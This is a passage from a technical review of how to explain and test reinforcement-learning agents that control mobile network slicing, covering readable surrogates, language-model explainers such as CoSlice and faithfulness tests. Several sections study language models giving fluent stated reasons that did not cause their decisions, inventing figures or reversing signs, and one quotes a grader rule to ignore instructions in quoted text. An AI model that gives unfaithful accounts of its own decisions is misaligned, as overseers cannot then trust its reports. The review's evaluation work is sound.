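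He and Liu then used short if-then rules to choose among five controllers, three of them neural. A language model rewrote the rules whenever a new network arrived, and each revision had to pass a simulated test on every network served so far. The average reached 1.79. An engineer can read the rules to see why they selected a controller, but they don't explain why a neural controller then picked a particular bitrate. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) avoid neural controllers altogether in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, where a language model writes readable code for web caching and congestion control.

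### Guo's explainable twin

To keep the neural agent's performance, Guo proposed running an explainable "XAI twin" in parallel with it. This twin would copy the agent, not the communication network. The neural agent would keep control, and engineers would get their explanations from the twin.

The main objection is that such an explanation describes the twin rather than the agent. Rudin argues that an explanation model can't match the original perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. At two decisions a second, a twin that agrees with the slicing agent on 95% of decisions would still disagree with it 8,640 times a day. Engineers would also have two models to troubleshoot.

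Even when the two give the same output, they may rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software used in the US justice system to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and, because their model depended on race, accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a twin's rules could tie the cut to a growing broadband buffer when the agent had responded to the number of packets sent. Both explanations would fit equally well until the KPIs stopped being correlated.

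A twin can still help an engineer check the agent. If the two choose different actions, that could alert the engineer to an unusual decision. The engineer could also test the twin's reason by changing the readings behind it and seeing how a copy of the agent responds. But if the twin performs well enough to run the network, putting it in control removes the problem.

### When to choose a readable controller

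The first thing to check is whether experts can describe the situation with a few meaningful inputs. If they can't, a short program will probably perform badly, and a program that performs well may be too long to read.

The operator should also compare the readable controller with the one already in use. Suppose a neural agent earns 20% more reward than the current hand-tuned settings. A readable controller that earns 78% of the agent's reward would then earn 1.20 × 0.78 ≈ 0.94 times as much as the hand-tuned settings, so the operator would do better to keep the current settings.

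Readable rules are most valuable when someone has to approve or repair the controller. A reader can prove in a minute from the four handover rules that no phone ever moves to a cell with a signal score of 0.12 or less. Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed to verify such properties for a neural network rises exponentially with the network's size and running time.

The operator should measure how often a shield replaces the controller's actions, which Lu and colleagues don't report for DeRAN. If the shield replaces one action in three, the readable rules explain only two-thirds of the actions taken. A high rate also suggests that the rules need improvement.

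Even a fully readable controller leaves some of the eight questions unanswered. Its rules show why it acted, why it didn't do something else, when it acts this way and what would have changed the action. They don't predict the result or show whether the situation is unfamiliar.

Before handing over control, the operator can run the new controller in shadow mode, which Lu and colleagues describe in their survey of deep reinforcement learning for radio networks. The new controller receives live measurements and proposes actions, but the existing controller still runs the network. This reveals timing faults, forbidden actions and cases where the two controllers' actions differ. Shadow mode can't show how the new controller's actions would have affected the network, so the operator still needs a limited live trial.

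## Asking and answering in plain language

Explaining a neural agent's action takes expertise, because someone has to choose a method, find the right step in the log, run the software and interpret its output. Language models, which are neural networks that generate text, can do much of this work, so an engineer only has to type a question. But they can make mistakes, and their fluent wording makes these hard to notice.

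*Large Language Model (LLM)-enabled Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several roles for language models in wireless networks, including policy interpreter, which explains another agent's decisions, and decision-maker, which helps control the network. An operator should treat explanations from these two roles differently. A separate method can supply the reasons for another agent's decision, leaving the policy interpreter only to word them. When a decision-maker explains its own decision, it generates both the decision and the reasons, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons led to the decision.

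### From a typed question to a checked answer

A system that answers typed questions about an agent has to do five things:

1. Identify the type of question, the slice, the time and any alternative action the engineer has in mind.
2. Fetch the entry for that step from the decision log, and check whether another program replaced the agent's action.
3. Run the method that suits the question on the logged readings.
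4. Put the result into words, and check each claim against the log and the method's output.
5. Remember the step, the action and the alternative, so that the engineer can ask a follow-up question.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that does most of this for an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. One language model, the coordinator, chooses the method. Other models explain the results and write code when a question requires it. On 90 test questions of five types, the coordinator's accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the weakest model to 97.5% with the best one, which was also given a few labelled examples. Most mistakes involved requests that fit more than one type, such as "keep the same action".

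The system can help the engineer notice such mistakes by showing its interpretation above each answer, for example "Why the agent cut the low-latency slice to 6 blocks instead of leaving it at 12".

Vague words need the same treatment. When someone asks why the agent didn't act more conservatively, Kim and colleagues turn the word into a smoothing factor $\alpha$ and calculate what the smoother actions would have been:

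$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\big(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's own action. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the first step would have cut the 12 blocks to 12 + 0.3 × (6 − 12) = 10.2 instead of 6. With $\alpha = 0.7$, it would have cut them to 7.8. Both are more conservative than the real cut, but the factory's robots might keep working with ten blocks but not with eight, so the engineer needs to see which value the system chose.

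Engineers can also ask about a completely different policy. A language model writes the policy as code, and a simulator runs it. Because the code may not match the request, a second language model checks the result and a third suggests repairs. For a simple request, such as always keeping at least 12 blocks in the low-latency slice, the engineer can check the code by reading it.

The coordinator returns an error when no available method fits a question. All 90 test questions fit one, so the accuracy figures don't measure how reliably it returns that error when it should. Even a question of a familiar type may have no answer in the records.

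### Three questions about the incident

Suppose the engineer types, "Why did the low-latency slice lose six blocks just after two o'clock?" (The time and figures are invented.) The system searches the log for a drop of six blocks and finds one at 14:03:20. The proposed and executed actions match, so the agent itself made the cut. The system runs SHAP on the nine KPI groups and replies, "The agent made the cut mainly because the low-latency buffer read empty and the broadband buffer was growing. With typical values for both, the probability of the cut would have been 0.05 instead of 0.46." Each figure links to its calculation.

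The engineer follows up with "Would it have left the slice alone if the buffer had been fuller?" The engineer doesn't specify a time or a buffer, so the system takes both from the first exchange and shows them with its answer. It uses a counterfactual search to reply, "Probably. If at least four of the ten readings had been above 20 kilobytes, keeping 12 blocks would have been the most likely action." The answer begins with "probably" because the agent draws its actions at random.

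The third question is "Did it expect the buffer to stay empty?" The log contains the critic's estimate of 40 but no buffer forecast. The correct reply is: "We can't tell from the records. The agent does not forecast buffer sizes, and its estimate of 40 combines all three slices. A simulation could show what was likely to happen, but not what the agent expected."

A language model could easily explain the cut by writing "The agent expected the buffer to stay empty" even when the log contains no forecast, because the sentence sounds natural and fits the rest of the conversation. The safest protection is an ordinary program that checks whether the log has the necessary fields before the language model writes anything. If there is no forecast, the program returns a fixed reply.

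Kim and colleagues answer questions about expected outcomes by simulating the most likely future. This is useful to an engineer, as long as the engineer is told that the forecast comes from the simulator and not the agent.

### How accurately language models explain other agents

Researchers began building chatbots for this purpose soon after ChatGPT appeared. *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023) introduced Chat4XAI, which didn't need every possible question and answer to be written in advance. In *Leveraging LLMs to eXplain DRL Decisions for Transparent 6G Network Slicing*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini then combined a language model with reward decomposition, which splits an agent's reward into a separate part for each aim.

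The agent decides which requests for new slices a provider should accept to maximize its profit. A person first states their role, such as AI expert or slice manager, and whether they want an explanation of one step or several. The reward decomposition module produces a file showing how much each factor contributed. The system then sends that file, the question and an expert-written description of the network to GPT-3.5, which writes an answer suited to the person's role.

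One difficulty arises before the language model writes anything, because the file lists operating time as a factor in a slice's profit alongside the costs. The profit is the slice's hourly revenue minus its hourly costs, multiplied by its operating time. Suppose a slice earns 10 an hour, costs 4 an hour for computing and 2 for bandwidth, and runs for five hours. Its profit is 50 − 20 − 10 = 20. Operating time multiplies all three terms, so it has no separate share of the profit. The chatbot can't explain operating time's contribution correctly unless the developers define what that contribution means.

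Ameur and colleagues asked technical experts to count hallucinations, which are statements that a language model makes up. They found 15 in the answers to 200 questions taken from a bank of prepared templates, a rate of 7.5%. The number rose to 30 when people wrote their own questions without enough context. If errors are independent, an engineer who asks ten template questions has a 54% chance of getting at least one hallucination.

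Some of these errors are avoidable. One example question is how many slices the agent admitted over a range of steps. An ordinary program can count them exactly, so there is no reason to have a language model estimate the number. Some templates are for questions about how often the system makes errors, which can't be answered from a file of reward contributions. Templates also restrict what people can ask, so they are poorly suited to interrogation. A better compromise is to let engineers type freely, then show them the closest template and ask if that's what they meant.

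Ameur and colleagues also measured how stable the explanations were when the input changed slightly. This is useful, but stable explanations can still be wrong, because a chatbot may repeat the same mistake each time.

Gross and Spieker (2026) tested accuracy more directly in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. They used small problems, such as crossing a slippery grid, for which software can compute exact answers, and asked language models which action was best in a given state or whether the goal was still reachable. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model passed 70%, but a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing. They deliberately chose hard cases, so the models might do better on typical ones. But a mobile network is far more complex than these problems, so there is good reason not to let a language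 model work out for itself why an agent acted.

Language models can still make mistakes when they are given the output of an explanation method. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave language models the state, the action and attribution scores from integrated gradients. Models that they only prompted to reason step by step made frequent errors. Additional training helped small models most, improving the logical soundness of their explanations by 58% and their agreement with the attribution scores by 52%.

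### Too slow, and likely to invent things?

Jabbari and colleagues, who built SIA, object to explanations from language models, which they say can't keep up with control loops that take tens of milliseconds and may hallucinate.

The first objection is correct for explanations inside the control loop. In CoSlice, a slicing system described below, a fairly small language model took 508 milliseconds per response on a powerful graphics processor, while the neural agents took 6.5 milliseconds. At 508 milliseconds each, explaining one cell's 172,800 daily slicing decisions one after another would take more than 24 hours.

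But nobody reads 172,800 explanations a day. People mostly ask about a few steps after the event, so a half-second delay hardly matters. Even when someone has to approve a change beforehand, they usually take longer to read the explanation than the language model took to write it.

The second objection is more serious, as the count by Ameur and colleagues shows. One way to address it is to use a language model only to interpret the question, and to write the answer by filling logged values into fixed sentences. The answer is stiff but can't contain an invented number, and engineers will probably accept the stiffness. A letter to the factory's manager needs more natural wording, so a language model could draft it, as long as each claim is checked before the letter is sent.

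### CoSlice: a language model that helps run the network

These safeguards rely on a separate method to supply the reasons. *CoSlice* (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026) instead uses a language model that takes part in control and writes its own reasons. Each slice has a small neural agent that runs in the near-real-time controller and requests resource blocks. The language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has four billion parameters and coordinates the agents from the slower controller. It periodically reads a report on recent traffic and adjusts how each agent balances meeting the slice's service-level agreement (SLA) against using few blocks.

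In one published example, the weight on the SLA starts at 0.50 for every slice. The coordinator raises it to 0.60 for the broadband and low-latency slices and lowers it to 0.40 for machine-type traffic. It writes a short reason for each change, citing figures from the report.

On an emulated network, CoSlice reduced average SLA violations by 19.4% with three slices and 37.9% with six, compared with the best alternative. The coordinator accounted for only part of this reduction. Adding it to otherwise independent agents reduced average violations by 7.6% with three slices and 1.0% with six, though it helped more with the worst violations. Training the agents in advance to respond to different weights made a larger difference.

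Wang and colleagues say the written reasons are important for trustworthy network management. But their experiments measure service quality and speed, which don't show whether the reasons are true, because a coordinator could improve the network and still give a false reason for changing a weight.

Even if the coordinator's reason is true, it explains only the first stage of the decision, when the coordinator sets the weights. Each agent then draws its request at random from a range it has learned, and the system scales all the requests down if they exceed the available blocks. Suppose the low-latency slice lost six blocks just after the coordinator raised its SLA weight. The reason would explain why the weight rose, but the engineer would still have to find out whether the agent, the random draw or the scaling caused the cut.

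### Why stated reasons can differ from real ones

A language model generates text one piece at a time, each based on the text before it. In CoSlice's published example, each reason comes after the action it justifies. If the coordinator generated them in that order, the text of the reason can't have influenced the action. The same figures may have led to both, but the model may also have produced a plausible justification for an action it had already written.

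*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that explanations of this kind are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that language models may give coherent but misleading reasons because of bias or a tendency to please the user. It also cites evidence that models that perform about equally well can give substantially different explanations for their decisions. Asking for an explanation can also make the decision worse, so an operator should test a coordinator with and without asking it for written reasons.

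*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated reasoning may not be what caused its output, but also reports evidence that written reasoning can affect the output in sufficiently large models. CoSlice's coordinator is small by current standards, so this evidence offers little support for thinking that its stated reasoning does so.

Training may make language models' explanations of their decisions more faithful. Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two models, each with eight billion parameters, for disclosing the factors that affected their decisions. Their faithfulness scores rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on tasks left out of training. For CoSlice, the low scores before training matter more than the large improvement. The models' disclosures then had almost no relation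 to what had affected their decisions, although both models were twice the size of CoSlice's coordinator.

Instead of relying on stated reasons, an operator can record results. *ORION* (Mayaleh, Bannour and Yellas, 2026) uses a language model to propose where a new slice's software should run. For each attempt, it stores the network conditions, the plan and whether the plan proved feasible, and the model uses these records for later plans. Using these records increased the share of accepted slices by 4.6 to 11.5 percentage points. The records show which plans work under which conditions, but not why the model proposed a particular plan.

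### Checking each claim against the log

However an operator uses a language model, they can check its text by splitting it into separate claims and comparing each one with the records. The table compares some of the claims in CoSlice's published example in this way. Violations are in percentage points, and a 95th percentile of 49.225 means that 5% of the measurements were worse than that.

| Claim by the coordinator | What the traffic report shows | Result |
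|---|---|---|
| Broadband's 95th-percentile violation is 49.225 | 49.225 | Correct |
| Broadband's rate of severe events is 0.252 | 0.252 | Correct |
| Low throughput contributes 9.063 to broadband's average violation | An average of 9.224, with no breakdown in the abridged report that Wang and colleagues print | Possible, but needs the full report |
| High latency contributes 12.743 to the low-latency slice's average violation | An average of 14.775, again with no breakdown | Possible, but needs the full report |
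| Machine-type traffic had no severe events | A rate of 0.000 | Correct |
| Machine-type traffic "can safely prioritize PRB saving" (use fewer blocks) | Nothing about the future | A prediction, to compare with the next report |

An ordinary program can check most of these claims if the language model has to attach the name of a log field to every number. The program should compare the units, the time and the slice as well as the number itself. It should reject any figure without a source, even if it looks plausible.

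The direction of an effect also needs checking. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, mention an audit of credit-scoring explanations in which language models reversed the signs of the attributions they received, despite careful prompts. In the incident, an answer could correctly give the broadband buffer a score of 0.18 but wrongly say that the buffer made the cut less likely. A program that compared only the size of the number would miss the error.

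Pan and colleagues checked their own system in a similar way. They trained a small language model to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses affect students' chances of going to college, and to explain each estimate. In 98.8% of cases the explanation passed the audit, and none contained a made-up quantity. However, when the statistical model that supplied the training examples was inaccurate, the language model repeated its errors just as fluently, so a claim can match its source and still be wrong.

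Checking claims without numbers requires judgement. *Loyal Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that grades another model's reasons. The grader assesses each reason separately, using only the evidence that the reason cites. Fully supported reasons score 85 to 100, and partly supported ones score below 50. The grader must ignore whether the decision was good, since a good decision can come with a false reason. It must also never follow instructions in quoted text. An operator needs this last rule too, because the log may contain free text from other programs or from people who replaced an action.

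Such graders are imperfect but useful. Belouadah and colleagues found that a language model's grades had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of human assessors. It makes sense to check numbers with an ordinary program, grade the remaining claims with a language model, and have a person review the ones the model marks as doubtful.

These checks find invented content but not omissions. CoSlice instructs the coordinator to consider how many blocks the slices request and how they compete for capacity. According to the report, the three slices together requested about 104% of the available blocks on average, but none of the three reasons mentions this shortage. The reasons would pass the checks whether the coordinator ignored the shortage or considered it without disclosing it.

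A fact can also be correct without being the reason for a decision. Broadband's rate of severe events was 0.252, but that doesn't show the rate led the coordinator to raise the weight. To find out, the operator has to change the figure in the report and rerun the coordinator several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

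## Testing whether an explanation is true of the agent

Changing an input and rerunning the system is also the most direct way to test an explanation of the slicing agent. This is easier with the slicing agent than with a language model because the log contains the agent's exact input and a copy of the agent returns the same probabilities every time. The test measures faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the agent's action. Studies often report other measures, such as how well a surrogate controls the network or how clearly a description reads, but a false explanation can do well on both.

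### Four measures that can disagree

Agreement is the share of situations in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* defines it as

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s) = \pi_{\text{agent}}(s)\}$$

where the sum counts the matches. The result depends heavily on which situations $S$ contains. A surrogate that agrees with the slicing agent on 98% of a day's 172,800 decisions gets 3,456 of them wrong. Suppose the cell is congested at 5,000 steps and 3,000 of the errors fall there. The surrogate then agrees with the agent at only 40% of the congested steps, compared with 99.7% of the rest. Engineers mostly ask about congested moments, so for their purposes this surrogate is usually wrong.

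Researchers also measure the reward a surrogate earns when it runs the network alone. In an intervention test, the engineer uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do after a change in its input, makes the change and counts the correct predictions. Stability measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Each of these measures can give a good result while the other three give bad ones:

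| Good result | Example | Why the other results are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A tree with thousands of narrow branches that matches the agent at quiet steps | It mishandles congestion, so it earns little and predicts the agent's response to fuller buffers badly. A tiny change in the input can lead to a different branch. |
| Reward | An equally large tree, trained to do better than the agent | It makes different choices, so it neither matches the agent nor predicts its responses, and its reasons also jump between branches. |
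| Intervention | "One more kilobyte in the low-latency buffer would have stopped this cut" | This is true of a near tie at one step. It fails as a general rule, and a slightly different input needs a different explanation. |
| Stability | "The low-latency buffer", as the answer to every question | The answer never changes, but it doesn't specify any action, so it can't match the agent, run the network or predict a response. |

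Reward is especially easy to mistake for faithfulness. Meng and colleagues altered their tree to choose Pensieve's neglected bitrates more often. The change made the tree a better controller than Pensieve, by 4% at the 75th percentile on one set of recordings, but a worse description of Pensieve.

A surrogate can also do well on everything except the intervention test. For example, an agent might cut the low-latency slice's resource blocks when the slice's buffer is empty, while its surrogate predicts a cut when the slice has sent no packets. Both conditions usually hold at the same time, so the surrogate matches the agent, earns the same reward and gives stable reasons. But if the slice's phones lose their signal, packets fill the buffer and none get through, so the agent keeps the blocks in place while the surrogate predicts a cut.

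No amount of ordinary log data would reveal this difference if the two conditions always occurred together. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess the first from observed traces, but assessing the second requires interventions.

If the agent's choice changes sharply at 5 kilobytes, a true explanation should change there too. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises measures of explanation stability that largely ignore such differences in a model's output, because an engineer who uses them can blame the explanation method for a weakness of the neural network. When testing stability, an engineer should compare explanations only between inputs that the agent treats almost alike.

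### Randomising the agent

An explanation of what an agent has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea in two tests for image classifiers. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

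Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they could not show what the network had learned. The maps looked plausible because they traced the outlines in the picture, as an edge detector does without a neural network.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In one example, a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the sizes of the scores stayed correlated with the originals. But the signs had changed, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the map can show the input's shape whatever the weights are. With a baseline of zero, the slicing agent's ten zero buffer readings would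 score zero whether its weights were trained or random.

If a saliency map changes when the network's weights are randomized, that is only weak evidence that the original map described something the network had learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, and this noise alone could change the map.

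### Changing the game

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. Some of the claims could not have been refuted, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

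Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims on agents that play Atari games, using a version of the games that let them change the game state and not just the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents are known for digging a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. When they moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow it.

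In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down, with 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps for each condition. The total reward changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, but the maps stayed much the same. Differences in the maps correlated only weakly with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The third claim was that the map highlighted enemies because they were close, but moving them nearer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

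These results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout agent might aim at tunnels only on the side where it usually digs them, in which case the original map was right and the general claim was wrong. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it couldn't distinguish changes that harmed the agent badly from changes that harmed it less.

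Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and stating each hypothesis in three parts: what the map highlights, what the agent has learned from it, and what the agent does as a result. For the incident, the hypothesis might be that the low-latency buffer scores highest, that the agent has learned to treat an empty buffer as a lack of demand, and that it therefore gives the slice's blocks to broadband when the broadband buffer grows. An engineer can change or observe what each part describes.

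### Recent tests

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test on reinforcement learning agents. The researchers trained three agents to play Crafter, an open-world survival game, with different rewards. One agent sought diamonds, another hoarded items, and the third received a penalty for attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the agent would do after a specific change to the game. The researchers then tested the predictions by making the changes and running the agent, so the language model did not judge its own predictions.

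Over 41 scenarios, explanations from a simple language-model system scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of their predictions came true. Giving the model explanation tools such as SHAP in a structured workflow raised that share to 17%, and asking it to reflect on its draft gave 18%. The share rose to 46% when the system split the draft into claims and tested the doubtful ones by running the agent on changed situations.

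The 46% is not the share of true statements, because each explanation leads to its own predictions, and a cautiously worded one may lead to easier predictions. The winning system also checked its claims with the same kind of test that later graded it, which probably raised its score. Still, the results for fluency and reflection are a strong reason not to accept an explanation because it reads well, or because the model that wrote it still rates it as correct after reviewing it.

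Tests show that attribution methods are better at identifying which inputs matter than whether those inputs raise or lower the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of artificially changing those features. The scores correlated with how much a feature mattered, at about 0.26 to 0.28, but not significantly with whether it pushed the output up or down. Features inside a language model differ from KPIs, so these figures may not apply to the slicing agent, but an engineer should test the direction of an effect separately from its size.

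Different methods can also identify different causes. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) explains agents that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. For one type of agent, gradients assigned about 60% of the credit to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share, more than 40%, to delivery times. The two results could both be right, since gradients measure the effect of small changes in the input and integrated gradients measure the effect of its whole difference from a baseline. But a dispatcher who saw only one result would get a different reason for the same decisions depending on which method was used.

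Afifi also uses a more practical version of the randomisation test. It perturbs the inputs with the highest scores, measures how often the action changes, and repeats this on a copy of the agent with random weights. If the action changes about equally often for both agents, the scores can't be trusted.

### Agents whose rule is known in advance

All these tests rely on inferring what the agent really does. An engineer can avoid this by writing a simple controller and testing the explanation method on it, because the correct explanation is then known in advance. The three Crafter agents are close to this case, but their designers knew only the rewards, and a trained agent may not do what it is rewarded for.

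DeRAN's published rules, from Lu and colleagues, would make good test cases. Take their formula for the low-latency slice's score:

$$z = 1.74\,c_{\text{stress}} + 1.26\,c_{\text{stress}}^2 + 0.62\,c_{\text{stress}}\,c_{\text{load}} - 0.74\,c_{\text{quality}}$$

With stress, load and quality all at 0.5, the true gradients are 3.31 for stress, 0.31 for load and −0.74 for quality. The formula doesn't contain the fourth concept, broadband demand, so its gradient is zero. A method that gives broadband demand a large share of the credit for $z$ has failed.

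Some versions of SHAP would fail this test. One kind fills in missing values from similar logged situations to avoid impossible inputs. If broadband demand and slice load rise together in the log, it can attribute load's effect on the agent's output to demand.

Counterfactual searches can be tested against the handover rules. Suppose the current cell's signal score is 0.50, the target's is 0.60, the target's load is 0.40 and service degradation is 0.30. None of the rules triggers a handover. The first rule requires the target's signal score to exceed the current cell's by more than 0.12, so raising the target's score to just above 0.62 is enough. A search that returns a lower load instead is wrong, because no reduction in load would change the decision.

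A method that handles short formulas correctly may still fail on a neural network, so the engineer can also test it on a copy of the real agent, replacing one KPI in the copy's input with a constant. That KPI can no longer affect the copy's actions, so any explanation that attributes an action to it is false.

### The evidence behind the network systems

By these standards, the evidence for explanation systems built for networks is thin. Duttagupta and colleagues judged SymbXRL's explanations by a qualitative analysis of how compact and clear they were. Both qualities matter to a reader, but a false explanation can have them too. SymbXRL's counts accurately describe the agent's logged actions, but the evaluation doesn't test whether the KPI states in its statements caused those actions.

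For Metis's routing masks, Meng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between the traffic on each link and the sum of its mask values, and they take this as a sign that the interpretations are reasonable. But the sum grows with the number of routes that use the link. If every mask value were 0.5, the sum would be 5 for a link on ten routes and 1 for a link on two. Busy links usually carry more routes, so even meaningless masks could produce a high correlation. Recomputing the correlation with shuffled mask values would show how much of the 0.81 comes from the number of routes.

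Their rerouting test is better evidence because the masks could have failed it. Their predictions about delay held for 72% of the pairs of routes, compared with about 50% for guessing. All the pairs came from routes starting at four nodes of one network, so many overlap.

Meng and colleagues also found that their trees mispredicted the agents' decisions 1.2 to 1.7 times less often than LIME and a similar method did. This comparison measured only agreement with the agents' decisions and did not test the effect of changing the inputs. Meng and colleagues accept that interpretations can be wrong, but expect operators to spot the rare errors easily because the interpretations are concise. The Crafter results suggest that errors may be harder to spot, since the least faithful explanations there were among the most fluent.

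Nowosadko and colleagues compared their self-explaining controller's scores with three other attribution methods. The scores correlated strongly with DeepLIFT and with InputXGradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, but at best weakly with a gradient-based version of SHAP. The strong correlations are less impressive than they seem. For one action with the score $f(x) = \sum_j \theta_j(x)\,x_j + b$, InputXGradient gives input $i$

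$$x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \theta_i(x)\,x_i + x_i\sum_j x_j\frac{\partial \theta_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The first term on the right is the controller's own explanation. The second is small if the weights barely change, as training encourages, so the two methods should agree almost by design. DeepLIFT adds little independent support. Adebayo and colleagues note that it is equivalent to InputXGradient for one common type of neural network when there are no bias terms and the baseline is zero. If these methods share an error, comparing them will not reveal it. The disagreement with SHAP deserved a follow-up test that changed the inputs and checked which method had predicted the response.

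Their stability measure also has a problem. As printed, it divides the change in the controller's output by the change in its inputs, so it measures how sharply the controller reacts rather than how much its explanation changes.

### Does a higher reward show that the explanation was true?

SymbXRL raised a scheduler's reward by replacing some of its actions, but this does not show that its explanations of the scheduler are correct. Choosing the replacements requires only a record of past actions and a way to find similar situations. Whether an action leads to a high reward in those situations depends on the network, not on the agent's reasons for choosing it.

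An agent might pick between two actions at random. In a certain kind of situation, one action earns an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.8, so the agent averages 0.7. Always reusing the better action raises this to 0.8, a gain of 14%, although the agent had no reason for its choices. An agent that already chooses the better action every time would gain nothing, even from a perfect explanation. The gain therefore depends on how much room the agent has to improve.

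SymbXRL's results fit this account. Agents that Duttagupta and colleagues trained for only 68 or 115 episodes at first performed worse than one trained for 205, but outperformed it once SymbXRL began replacing their actions. The researchers suggest that Metis barely improved the scheduler's reward because it may not have fully captured what the agent had learned. But Metis imitates the agent, so even a perfect imitation would not improve the reward.

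Reward can also fall without an explanation becoming less faithful. Removing DeRAN's shields lowered its reward but left its formulas unchanged, so they were as faithful to the neural agent as before.

A gain suggests that SymbXRL's categories group situations usefully. To find out whether the explanations contribute anything more, researchers could use the raw KPIs to look up similar situations, without symbols or graphs, and compare the gains. If the gains were equal, the store of past actions would be enough to account for the improvement.

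Reward can be evidence for an explanation that predicts a particular fault and its repair in advance. Meng and colleagues connected the previous bitrate directly to Pensieve's output, and Pensieve improved, which supports the claim that this input is important for choosing bitrates well. The support would be stronger if the same change to a supposedly unimportant input had brought no improvement.

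### A test procedure

People can also manipulate explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks that alter the output of saliency methods. A supplier also has a commercial interest in making its agent appear to act for good reasons. The operator should therefore choose the test situations itself, keep them private, and test the version of the agent that runs the network.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks researchers to report at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness, one of stability, and any known failures that could affect their method. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that recent evaluation frameworks mainly suit supervised learning and don't apply directly to reinforcement learning, where an action affects later inputs. The sequence below starts with the least demanding checks and adds a step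 for the effects of actions on later inputs.

The engineer should set the pass marks before seeing results and use many cases. If 45 of 50 predictions are correct, the true rate could still be from about 78% to 97%.

1. Write down the claim, with the readings involved, the change to make and the action to expect. Reject any claim that no result could contradict.
2. Rerun the logged step on the stored copy. Reject the explanation if the copy's probabilities differ from the logged ones, or if it credits the agent with an action that another program chose.
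3. Try the method on a controller with a known rule, then on a copy of the agent with one KPI held constant. Reject the method if it gives substantial credit to an input that has no effect.
4. Replace the agent's weights with random ones. Reject the method if the signed scores stay close to the originals.
5. Change the readings that the explanation names, keeping the situation realistic, and separately change some that it calls unimportant. Reject the explanation if its predictions get the direction wrong, or do no better than always guessing that the action will stay the same.
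6. For a surrogate or a general rule, measure agreement separately at the kind of step people ask about. Reject it for those steps if it fails there, whatever its overall score.
7. Make small changes that leave the agent's probabilities almost the same. Reject the explanation if its main reasons change.
8. For a claim about several steps, let the agent continue in a simulator after the change. Reject the claim if the predicted sequence doesn't follow, unless the simulator also fails to reproduce what happened in the original incident. In that case the test has decided nothing.

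## Testing whether explanations help people judge the agent

An accurate explanation of the agent may still not help an engineer decide whether to approve a cut. It may take too long to read, or it may make a bad action sound sensible. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure how well those people judge the agent.

### Why more trust is the wrong target

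*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use automated systems and advises designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Too much trust can be as harmful as too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

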